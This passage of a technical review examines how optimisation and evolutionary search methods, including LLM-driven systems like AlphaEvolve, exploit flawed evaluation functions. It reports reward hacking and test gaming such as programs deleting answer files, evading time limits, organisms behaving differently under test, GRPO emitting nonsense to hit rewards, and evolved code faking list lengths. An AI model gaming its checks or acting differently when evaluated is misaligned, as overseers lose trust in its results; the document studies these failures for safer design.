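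The tie on the uncertainty inequality led to the most useful result. In this problem, a program looks for a function that gives the lowest possible upper bound on a constant. The standard formulation builds the function from a few Hermite polynomials and leaves only three coefficients to choose. With this formulation, AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the study all lowered the earlier bound of 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers allowed more polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. A more restrictive formulation made results worse in the packing problem, where every method ended at 2.514 when the researchers limited the circles to a radius of 0.1.

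A formulation is part of the evaluation function because it determines which candidates the function can score. If several search methods all stop improving at the same level, switching between them can't help, and the designer should work on the evaluation instead.

Prompts transferred less well than scores did. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as placing circles in the corners. It reached its best known packing in three out of three runs with these hints and in one out of three with a plain prompt. The samplers did worse with the same hints, scoring 2.626 and 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct mistakes specific to ShinkaEvolve. A designer who changes the search method should therefore reconsider the prompt, as well as any rewards added to guide the old method.

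### Noisy tests mislead every method

Gideoni and colleagues also used three search methods to design agent scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. They scored each scaffold by its accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with three attempts at each problem. They then tested the winning scaffolds on the 2025 competition.

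Every winner lost more than ten percentage points on the 2025 problems. A hand-written scaffold, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about five and beat them all. The 2025 competition may have been harder, but the winners also did worse when the researchers retested them on the 2024 problems, with ten attempts at each. The searches had selected lucky scaffolds, as we would expect from the earlier arithmetic on selecting from noisy scores. On retesting, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of outscoring the one from random sampling, so the more elaborate search gave no advantage.

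More attempts would reduce the noise, but evaluating a scaffold already costs $1 to $10. Each problem would need more than 60 attempts to bring the standard deviation of the scaffold's accuracy down to half a percentage point. The researchers recommend retesting only the top 20% of scaffolds, which costs about half as much as testing all of them thoroughly. For the final choice, they pick the scaffold most likely to outscore all the others if each runs once, rather than the one with the highest mean. With both changes, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

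This selection rule also changes the objective the designer is specifying. In an example from the paper, one scaffold always scores 20%, and another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The steady one usually wins, but the erratic one has the higher mean, 20.8%. If every correct answer is worth the same to the designer, the erratic scaffold has the higher expected utility.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

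Two search methods that generate the same number of candidate programs can use very different amounts of computation, though researchers often treat such comparisons as fair. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. An evolutionary system sends the model the program it is editing along with several earlier ones, so each new program uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens. An independent sample needs only the task description and uses 4,000 to 6,000. With equal numbers of programs, evolution therefore gets about six times as much computation.

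Oved and colleagues analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks. At equal token budgets, evolution's best result was at most 5% better than independent sampling's in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. Evolution led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Random sampling had also done worst on that problem in the ShinkaEvolve comparison, while sequential sampling, which builds on earlier programs, did best. Oved and colleagues suggest that many successive edits can improve good solutions to this problem, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

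Correcting for tokens made little difference on average. After the researchers removed programs that exploited the evaluation function, evolution led by a mean of 9% at equal numbers of programs and 7% at equal tokens. The number of combinations within 5% rose only from 11 to 12.

Changing the model that writes the programs made a larger difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5 mini, evolution beat independent sampling by an average of 30% on three of the tasks, even when both used the same number of tokens. Evolution was also still improving when the researchers ran out of independent samples to compare it with, so longer runs might have increased its lead. These results don't show that sampling will do as well on a new task, but a designer can test it at little cost before setting up something more complicated.

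### Which search methods find exploits

The removal of exploits changed one result far more than the token correction did. In a task where programs schedule 300 database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program scored five times as high as the best independent sample, because it scheduled only three of them. Among programs that scheduled all 300, AdaEvolve's lead was 2%. Oved and colleagues checked the best program from each run on every task:

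| Task | Invalid work that the evaluation function accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Scheduling 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data broadcasts | Misstating the cost of the plan | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | None | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | None | 0 of 120 |

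No system was reliably safer than the others. Exploits raised the best transaction-scheduling scores of AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve but not EvoX's, whereas EvoX's best score in the broadcast task depended on an exploit. In the serving task, all three would have delivered an invalid program without an extra check. Failures depended much more clearly on the evaluation function than on the system. The two mathematical tasks, whose evaluation functions themselves check the output, had no failures under any system.

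*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on simulations of 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers or regulators closed certain loopholes. A language model proposed strategies without being told to look for loopholes, and a simulator scored the outcomes. With equal numbers of attempts, reinforcement learning found 61% of the known loopholes, independent sampling 54%, evolutionary search 53%, and repeated prompting with a growing list of closed loopholes 43%.

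Reinforcement learning was the only method here that changed the model's weights, so its lead may be weak evidence about evolution in general. The theory of flawed scores also predicts this lead, since a stronger search tends to find more exploits. But every method found more than two-fifths of the loopholes, so a regulator who chose a weaker method to avoid exploitation would be only partly protected.

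A search method can also affect which honest agents survive. An experiment published in 2023 compared four evolutionary algorithms in two small grid worlds where agents could tamper with their own rewards. In one world, an agent earned points for every tomato plant that appeared watered. If it stepped on a particular tile, all the plants appeared watered to it, whether or not they were. A second score, hidden from the search, counted only points the agent earned as intended. Each algorithm ran ten times in each world, with a million evaluations per run.

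NEAT, an algorithm for evolving neural networks, selected agents by their points. Its top scorers tampered in both worlds, and it kept no agents that did the intended task well. In every run, two quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best agent found for each of many kinds of behaviour, retained agents that attempted the intended task. In the tomato world, this depended on a description of behaviour that the researchers had written for the task, covering how many plants an agent watered and how many positions it visited. When the algorithms compared agents only by their actions, they lost the agents that attempted the intended task, and one algorithm's final population consisted entirely of tamperers.

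The highest-scoring agents still tampered under the quality-diversity algorithms, and tampering became more common as the runs went on. But these algorithms let the designer work down the ranking to an agent that hadn't tampered, without restarting the search. This requires someone who can recognise tampering, because the evaluation function couldn't.

A new search method can also find an exploit that earlier methods missed. In 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter tried a basic evolution strategy on Atari games, which researchers had long used to test reinforcement learning. In the game Q*bert, their agent found a previously unknown bug. It could collect an enormous number of points by moving in a particular pattern, and it never became a skilled player. Earlier researchers had used the same game score, so years of apparently safe use with other methods don't guarantee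 that a score is safe with a new one. This single case can't show that evolution strategies find more bugs than reinforcement learning does.

### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning on language models

Companies usually fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned them with an evolution strategy instead, although many researchers had assumed this could not work with billions of weights. In each step, they scored 30 copies of the model, each with small random changes to all its weights.

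They compared it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The two methods used the same reward in a test that trained a model with 7 billion weights, Qwen2.5 7B, to give short answers:

R = −|length of the reply − length of the shortest correct answer|

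For the prompt "Solve: 3 + 5 =", the shortest correct answer is "8". The reply "The answer is 8" has 15 characters, so it scores −14. The reply "8" scores 0, but so does "#". The reward doesn't measure correctness, so both methods could use the same exploit.

There were only two training prompts, the sum and a question about whether penguins can fly. The researchers tested each trained model on eight other simple prompts, such as the capital of France, with 20 replies to each. They repeated each setting with four random seeds. They also measured the KL divergence between the trained and original models, which is larger the more the probabilities of their replies differ. For GRPO, they could add a penalty on this divergence, with a weight of β. The table shows rescaled rewards, where higher is better:

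| Method | β | Mean reward | Mean KL divergence | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None seen |
| Evolution strategy, smaller changes | No penalty | 0.889 | 0.274 | None seen |
| Evolution strategy, larger changes | No penalty | 0.919 | 0.813 | None seen |

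With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced models that replied with short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy reached similar rewards without a penalty and without this exploit. The averages leave out the models that used the exploit, so the table doesn't show how common they were.

If this result is reliable, it is a counterexample to the strongest claim of modularity. A designer who had used this reward safely with the evolution strategy would have had to add a penalty to the evaluation to prevent nonsense after switching to GRPO.

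Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an evolution strategy effectively selects for the average score of a group of similar models. Suppose a model that uses an exploit scores 10 but slightly altered copies of it average only 4, while an honest model scores 8 and its copies average 7. The evolution strategy then moves towards the honest model. The second is that GRPO chooses every token at random, so it has many chances to produce a single symbol that earns a high reward. The evolution strategy's copies always choose the most probable token, so a copy can produce nonsense only if its altered weights make nonsense the most likely reply. The researchers call their broader account of the difference a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

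The neighbourhood explanation implies only limited protection against exploits. If an exploit still works after small changes to the weights, its neighbourhood also scores well, and the evolution strategy will move towards it. The Q*bert agent shows that evolution strategies can find and keep exploits.

The test was also small, with 12 runs of the evolution strategy (four seeds in each of three settings). If each run had a 10% chance of leading to the exploit, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing none in 12. And since all the runs used the same two training prompts, they provide little evidence about other rewards.

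### Later comparisons of the two methods

Two later studies repeated the comparison of evolution strategies with GRPO, but for accuracy and lasting side effects rather than exploits. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used two small models and the evolution strategy code of Qiu and colleagues. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer model, Qwen3 4B. All three studies included Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target:

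| Study | Model | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 78.6% | 74.5% |

For the same two models, GRPO was clearly or slightly behind in Qiu and colleagues' results but ahead in Abdi and colleagues' results. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the GRPO software, its settings or the testing procedure could explain the difference. They also report each method's peak accuracy during training, whereas Qiu and colleagues report accuracy after a fixed amount of training. Whichever results are more accurate, a comparison of search methods can depend as much on how well researchers set up each method as on the methods themselves. On their other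 three tasks, Abdi and colleagues found gaps of about four percentage points or less, mostly in favour of GRPO.

The studies agree more about side effects. Abdi and colleagues trained one model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Under the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. The HellaSwag score stayed stable under GRPO.

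Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points under GRPO.

Hoy and colleagues also explain why the evolution strategy moves the weights so much further. Most weights have hardly any effect on the task's score, so along those directions the random changes accumulate like a random walk. If α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of weights and N the number of copies per step, the expected squared distance is

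α² · T · d / N

With α = 0.00075, 100 steps, about 4 billion weights and 30 copies, this comes to a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of about 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.28, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. Almost all of the movement was therefore unrelated to the task. The two methods reached similar accuracy but changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions.

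Qiu and colleagues treated low KL divergence as a sign that a model had kept its earlier abilities, and the evolution strategy did better on this measure. Results from Hoy and colleagues weaken this argument for evolution strategies. They also found a slightly lower divergence on Countdown itself, but training on one task tended to change the model's replies on other tasks more under the evolution strategy than under GRPO, although this varied widely across three seeds. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), no one has shown that KL divergence or distance between weights generally predicts forgetting.

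A reward for short answers measures neither correctness nor general knowledge. In these experiments, the evolution strategy was better at avoiding nonsense, while GRPO was better at preserving general knowledge. The safer method for a given score therefore depends on what the score doesn't measure.

### Which meaning of modularity holds up

All of these experiments support the weakest reading, which is that a new search method can run on the same scores. The evidence is least informative where researchers had already adjusted the score or the prompt to help the search, as in bin packing and circle packing.

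In the program-search experiments, scores stay about as high on most tasks when the search method changes, which supports the second reading. Sampling without feedback is an exception on the Heilbronn problem, and the gaps are larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result can depend on the language model. The evidence on evolution strategies and GRPO conflicts for Countdown and otherwise suggests that the two perform about equally. In the bin-packing experiment, which comes closest to what Agogino and Tumer had in mind, D kept its advantage after the search method changed.

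The third reading, that the agents still serve the designer's goal, has the least support. The conciseness test, the tomato world and Q*bert are all evidence against it, because each had a flawed score whose consequences depended on the search. The best evidence for it comes from the circle-packing and Heilbronn tasks, where 240 runs with three systems produced no invalid winners. But the goal in those tasks is a mathematical property that a computer can check completely, which is rarely possible for an agent's behaviour.

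## Case reports of evolved agents that missed the goal

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compiled the main collection of case reports on evolved agents, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked researchers for first-hand stories of surprising results, received 90 and published 32. Many date from the 1990s and 2000s. The systems were simple by today's standards, which makes it easier to see what went wrong.

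### Scores that measured the wrong thing

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He wanted them to move across the ground, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some turned somersaults and travelled further.

Falling scores well because it turns height into movement. For example, when a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways, an average of 0.5 metres per second over a 10-second test. A small creature that shuffles at 0.3 metres per second scores less. The tower is also easier to evolve, since any extra height raises the score, while a leg adds little to the score until the joints and the network work together.

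Sims kept creatures from gaining speed by falling over by letting each one settle before the test. The simulator ran without friction or muscle force until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tall creature had already fallen before its speed was measured. Later runs produced creatures that crawled, hopped and shuffled. Sims's web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes a video of outtakes.

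Peter Krcah, who built on this work with a different simulator, wanted to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but it sometimes produced tall towers that stood still.

Krcah then measured the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground, which would be zero for a motionless tower. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as high as the earlier jumpers. When he watched them, he saw that each was a long pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first instead of jumping, and the foot, which was the block he was measuring, swung high into the air.

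Lehman and colleagues do not report a final repair. Invented figures for four creatures, in centimetres, show why one is hard to find:

| Creature | Greatest height of centre of gravity | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Rise in centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small jumper | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Motionless tower | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Somersaulting pole | 60 | 65 | 0 |
| Folded creature that stands up | 25 | 0 | 20 |

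Each measure has a different winner, and none of them is the jumper. A designer could score each creature by the lower of the last two columns, which gives the jumper 7 and the others 0. But a creature that stood up while lifting its lowest block off the ground might outscore the jumper on this measure too.

Other scores left out things that experts take for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that scored twice as well as the best designs from an earlier study, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer's team used a standard geological criterion to search for underground layouts that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions. The highest-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of rock that an expert dismissed as absurd. Nobody had thought to exclude such solutions, so before these scores could be repaired, an expert had to state the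 unspoken requirement.

### Tests that were too few or too regular

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. It scores each version of a program by how many tests that version passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes made mistakes, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as being in order.

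An empty list passed the tests because it contained no two numbers in the wrong order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, which a human programmer would have known was required.

*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of GenProg's developers, describes a similar result with a web server. The server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. Given five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching a page, GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair, and more tests also led to a better repair of the sorting program.

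Adding tests does not help if they all share the same pattern. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed which objects were which in every generation, so networks could not inherit the answer. To their surprise, some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input.

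Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could score well by eating every other object. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem, but a longer alternating sequence would not have.

### Faulty simulators

In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved programs to stop aircraft on a runway. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable, and the program sets the brake pressure for each 10 metres of cable that unrolls. The score added up penalties for overrunning the cable and for too much force on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot, so a perfect score was zero.

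According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, though Feldt had expected the task to take many generations. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were braking so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. A recorded force of zero carried no penalty, so the most destructive braking earned the best score.

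In another account of this fault, the programs output "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. In both accounts, the simulator treated an invalid calculation as a safe landing.

Feldt corrected the fault. In the experiment he published, the best of 80 programs failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed about 1,300. He warns that the evaluation environment is a "single point of failure" because every program evolves in the same one.

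Some exploits combine several harmless-looking features of a simulator. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it assumed were more stable. The exploit worked like this:

1. Robots shrank to a few cells, so the simulator used long time steps.
2. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator noticed the collision.
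3. The simulator corrected the error by pushing the cells upwards.
4. The push supplied free energy, and the robot vibrated quickly across the floor.

The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a larger minimum size and changed how the simulator chose its time step. Sims's swimming creatures had gained free energy in a similar way, by twitching small body parts so fast that errors built up in the simulator's step-by-step approximation of their motion. The Q*bert bug described earlier shows that a commercial game can contain such faults too.

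### Evaluations that a candidate could alter or recognise

Another group using GenProg scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring software treated a missing answer and a missing output as a match, so it gave full marks.

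The deletion also gave the rest of the population perfect scores. Selection can't favor any candidate when all scores are equal, so a single candidate can disable the whole search.

GenProg produced many other programs that interfered with their own tests. One evaluation limited processor time to catch endless loops, and GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, using none. Weimer also mentions programs that shut down the process that had launched them, and a mismatch between two pieces of test software that made every crash count as a pass. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the evaluation function or forbidding certain actions eventually solved the GenProg problems they describe. Forbidding programs to change anything outside their own working area would be the more general fix for the deleted files, because it would also protect files that nobody has thought about.

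Weimer suggests checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. A designer can do this before starting a search. Trying an empty program would have exposed the fault in the sorting tests.

An opponent can also be part of the evaluation. In a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by placing a piece extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored board to include that square, ran out of memory and forfeited.

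Charles Ofria's experiment shows how candidates can evolve to behave differently during a test. He worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. They ran faster, and so replicated faster, if they performed certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication from speeding up. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

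Replication rates stayed constant at first, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Selection produced this behavior without any planning by the organisms. Mutants that did not replicate on the test inputs survived the test, and those that also replicated quickly in the normal environment left the most descendants.

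Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Organisms were tested only after a mutation, so if one passed by chance, its unchanged descendants could replicate faster without being tested again.

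The fix that worked was to track replication rates in the normal environment and remove any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. The organisms then had no separate test to detect or pass by luck.

### Why one patch leads to another

Lehman describes the usual response to exploits as a cycle. The experimenter chooses an intuitive score, the search produces a result that makes sense only in hindsight, the experimenter patches the score, and the next search may find a different exploit.

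William Punch worked with a group of physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the evolutionary search scored each arrangement by the energy the model calculated. The best-scoring arrangement had every atom at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, and the next search found an arrangement that broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

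A patch removes one exploit but may leave others in place. Suppose the best legitimate solution scores 10, and the search can also reach exploits that score 50, 30 and 15. The designer has to remove all three before the legitimate solution ranks highest, and may not see the second until the first is gone. A patch can also turn a behavior that used to score little into an exploit. Swinging one foot into the air added little to a creature's score under Krcah's first measure, but accounted for the whole score under his second.

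The more durable repairs removed what the exploit depended on. Letting creatures settle stopped tall bodies from gaining energy by falling, and Ofria's final method no longer relied on a separate test. Krcah's second measure excluded motionless towers but still let creatures benefit from height.

In a simulator, the main harm from repeatedly patching exploits is wasted time. When robots evolve in the real world, a designer who relies on patching discovers an exploit only after a robot has carried it out.

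Even a faultless evaluation function doesn't give the designer full control over what evolves. Evolved computer programs often fill up with code that has no effect on the score. Random changes to such a program are less likely to hit code that matters, so more of its offspring keep their parent's score. The extra code also makes the programs take longer to run and need more generations to improve. In another experiment, researchers let the mutation rate evolve, and selection reduced it to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so this helped in the short term but prevented later progress.

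### Surprises that served the goal

A surprising result can be what the designer wanted. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a standard problem in which a program has to forward the right one of several input signals. Some of the evolved programs seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected a fault in the scoring, so they tested one program on every possible input, and it was always correct. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software applied them. Feldt's early programs had looked just as suspicious, so an unexpectedly good score is a reason to investigate a candidate rather than reject it.

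Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They wondered whether the robots would steer smoothly, as in a well-known textbook design, but some instead spun as they approached the light. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at higher motor speeds than the textbook design, coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

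Antoine Cully and colleagues prepared a six-legged robot for possible damage by searching for the fastest gait for every combination of foot use. They assumed that no gait could work if none of the feet touched the ground. The search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Some solutions achieve the goal only under particular conditions. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism counted its steps and stopped at the end, but this would fail on a trail of a different length. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit that distinguished perfectly between two signals, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on quirks of one chip. Such a circuit is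 enough for a demonstration, but a manufacturer would need one that works on other chips.

### Why these stories give no failure rate

Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising results and published about a third of what they received. Their collection leaves out all the runs that went as planned, so it could make exploits seem more common than they are. Ordinary papers make exploits seem rarer, because researchers who find one usually fix the fault that allowed it, repeat the experiment and describe only the final version. Reviewers expect this, the exploit often has nothing to do with the research question, and surprise can seem too subjective for a scientific paper.

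Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common source of surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for. This belief is based on the experience of many practitioners, not on measurement. They suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined a report that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs. They found correct patches for only 2. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches gave the right output on the original tests. These patches had passed because some of the test scripts checked only whether the program finished without reporting an error. Of the 110 patches that did give the right output, 104 were equivalent to deleting part of the program.

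Qi and colleagues then repeated the searches that had produced incorrect patches, using corrected scripts and additional tests. These searches found no patches. In Weimer's examples, better tests had led to real repairs, but here they only excluded the exploits. One possible reason is that GenProg could seldom make the changes a correct repair required. Another is that most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so no partial repair could score higher than the original program.

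These figures describe one system and one set of defects, and Qi and colleagues judged 36 of the 105 to be deliberate changes rather than bugs. GenProg's developers also argue that deleting code is not always a failure. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recall a patch that closed a security hole in a web server by disabling one kind of text replacement. When they replayed past requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. Other deletions were harmful, and Qi and colleagues found some that created new security holes. A deletion is acceptable if nobody needs what it removes, but the number of tests passed doesn't measure whether anyone does.

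## Evolving programs with language models: what users report

GenProg repaired programs by deleting, copying and moving lines they already contained. Current systems use a language model to write the changes, so a candidate can contain code that no earlier candidate had. *ROAR* (2026) traces the approach from experiments in 2022 through Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve to open-source systems such as OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA. People now use these systems for real work, and several groups have described the exploits they encountered and how they tried to prevent them.

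### How the systems work

Bäuerle and colleagues explain that an AlphaEvolve user supplies a plain-language description of the problem, along with the starting program and evaluation function. The system stores the programs it has tried and their scores in a database. For each new edit, it picks one or more of these programs, with a bias towards high scores, and puts their code and the problem description into the language model's prompt.

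The database usually holds several separate populations, called islands, which occasionally exchange their best programs. Separating them keeps one early success from taking over the whole search. AlphaEvolve uses two kinds of model, a fast one to generate many ideas and a more powerful one to generate better ones.

Google has put some of the results into use. According to Novikov and colleagues, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a restricted preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and a general release followed in July 2026.

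### Why informed edits produce more inventive exploits

Random mutation easily finds an exploit only if the exploit takes very few changes or if no step towards it lowers the score. Many of GenProg's exploits took few changes, since a program needs little new code to delete a file or return an empty list.

One mathematician in Bäuerle and colleagues' study encountered a more elaborate exploit, in which the evolved program defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Faking a length this way typically requires a new class, a method that reports the false length, and a line that returns an object of that class. Any one of these alone leaves the score unchanged or crashes the program. If each had a one in a million chance of arising by random mutation, all three would appear together about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A language model can write all three in a single edit because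 it was trained on many programs that define their own lists.

The same knowledge also makes real improvements more likely, which is why people use these systems. Prompts often include the evaluation criteria and the results of earlier programs, which help the model improve a program but also reveal what the evaluation checks. The argument that informed edits produce more inventive exploits is based on how the edits work and on reported cases, not on a controlled comparison with random mutation.

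### Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve

Bäuerle and colleagues spent nine months developing an interface for AlphaEvolve with specialists inside Google, then gave it to the 11 outside mathematicians. They interviewed the participants, collected their messages to the development team and logged their experiments. Two researchers independently sorted the interviews and messages into themes.

The interface had two safeguards. Users could run the starting program and evaluation function in a quick local test, and a second AI agent, the critique agent, checked the setup for known ways of exploiting a score, using a list of patterns the AlphaEvolve team had seen during development. Users found the critique agent helpful, but exploits remained common once the search began. One participant said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating".

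Participants found these exploits mostly by looking at the mathematical objects the programs constructed, pictures of those objects, and the shape of the score curve. They rarely found them by reading the code, because a program could be more than 1,000 lines long. Many started with short exploratory runs, watching each one and changing the evaluation function before the next, and only later committed to runs lasting several days.

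Some changes helped guide the search rather than close a loophole. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. Because the number of cuts is a whole number, most edits left the score unchanged. The mathematician asked about partial scores, but worried that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

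A little arithmetic shows how high the penalty has to be. Let the score be the number of cuts plus a penalty λ for each missed edge, with lower scores better:

| Candidate | Score with λ = 0.01 | Score with λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cuts, no edge missed | 6 | 6 |
| 5 cuts, 20 edges missed | 5.2 | 35 |

With the small penalty, the incomplete solution scores better. If λ is greater than 1, the best-scoring solution is always complete, because adding one cut for each missed edge would improve any incomplete solution's score. The search can still pass through incomplete solutions on the way.

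The study didn't count exploits and had no comparison group without the critique agent. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their tools work. Their participants also had no strict limits on computing. A user who pays for each run can't restart as freely, so they have more reason to find faults before the search begins.

### Evolved probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, gave AlphaEvolve an existing design for a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. Google uses probes to detect people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 alternatives to the design in one run.

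The search score was a weighted error rate on validation data. The final test used different prompts and deliberately different kinds of prompt. The evolved design was better than the starting design on this test, but by less than the search scores had suggested:

| Measure on test data | Starting design | Final evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.53% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
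| Attacks missed in conversations with several turns | 35.9% | 32.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on harmless long prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Jailbreaks are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The search score left out jailbreaks and false alarms on long prompts, and the evolved design did worse on both. An earlier design from the same run missed 42.3% of the known jailbreaks. The worse results fit the theory that performance tends to fall on whatever a search's score omits, but the omission may not fully explain them. On a second set of disguised attacks, the probe's miss rate fell from 43.4% to 27.6%. The starting design also avoided false alarms on long prompts partly because it hardly ever raised an alarm on them, even when they contained attacks.

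Noise probably caused some of the gap between the search scores and the test results. The same probe design performs better or worse depending on the random seed used in training. Kramár and colleagues believe much of the large early gain in the search score came from designs with lucky seeds. They reduced the problem by training each design several times. On the test data, the evolved design was statistically indistinguishable from the researchers' best hand-designed ones.

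In a separate project, they used AlphaEvolve to write better jailbreaks for testing the probes. Some early runs produced extremely long jailbreaks that crashed the servers. The evaluation function counted a missing response as a successful attack, much as GenProg's scoring software had accepted a missing answer. Counting missing responses as failures reduced the problem.

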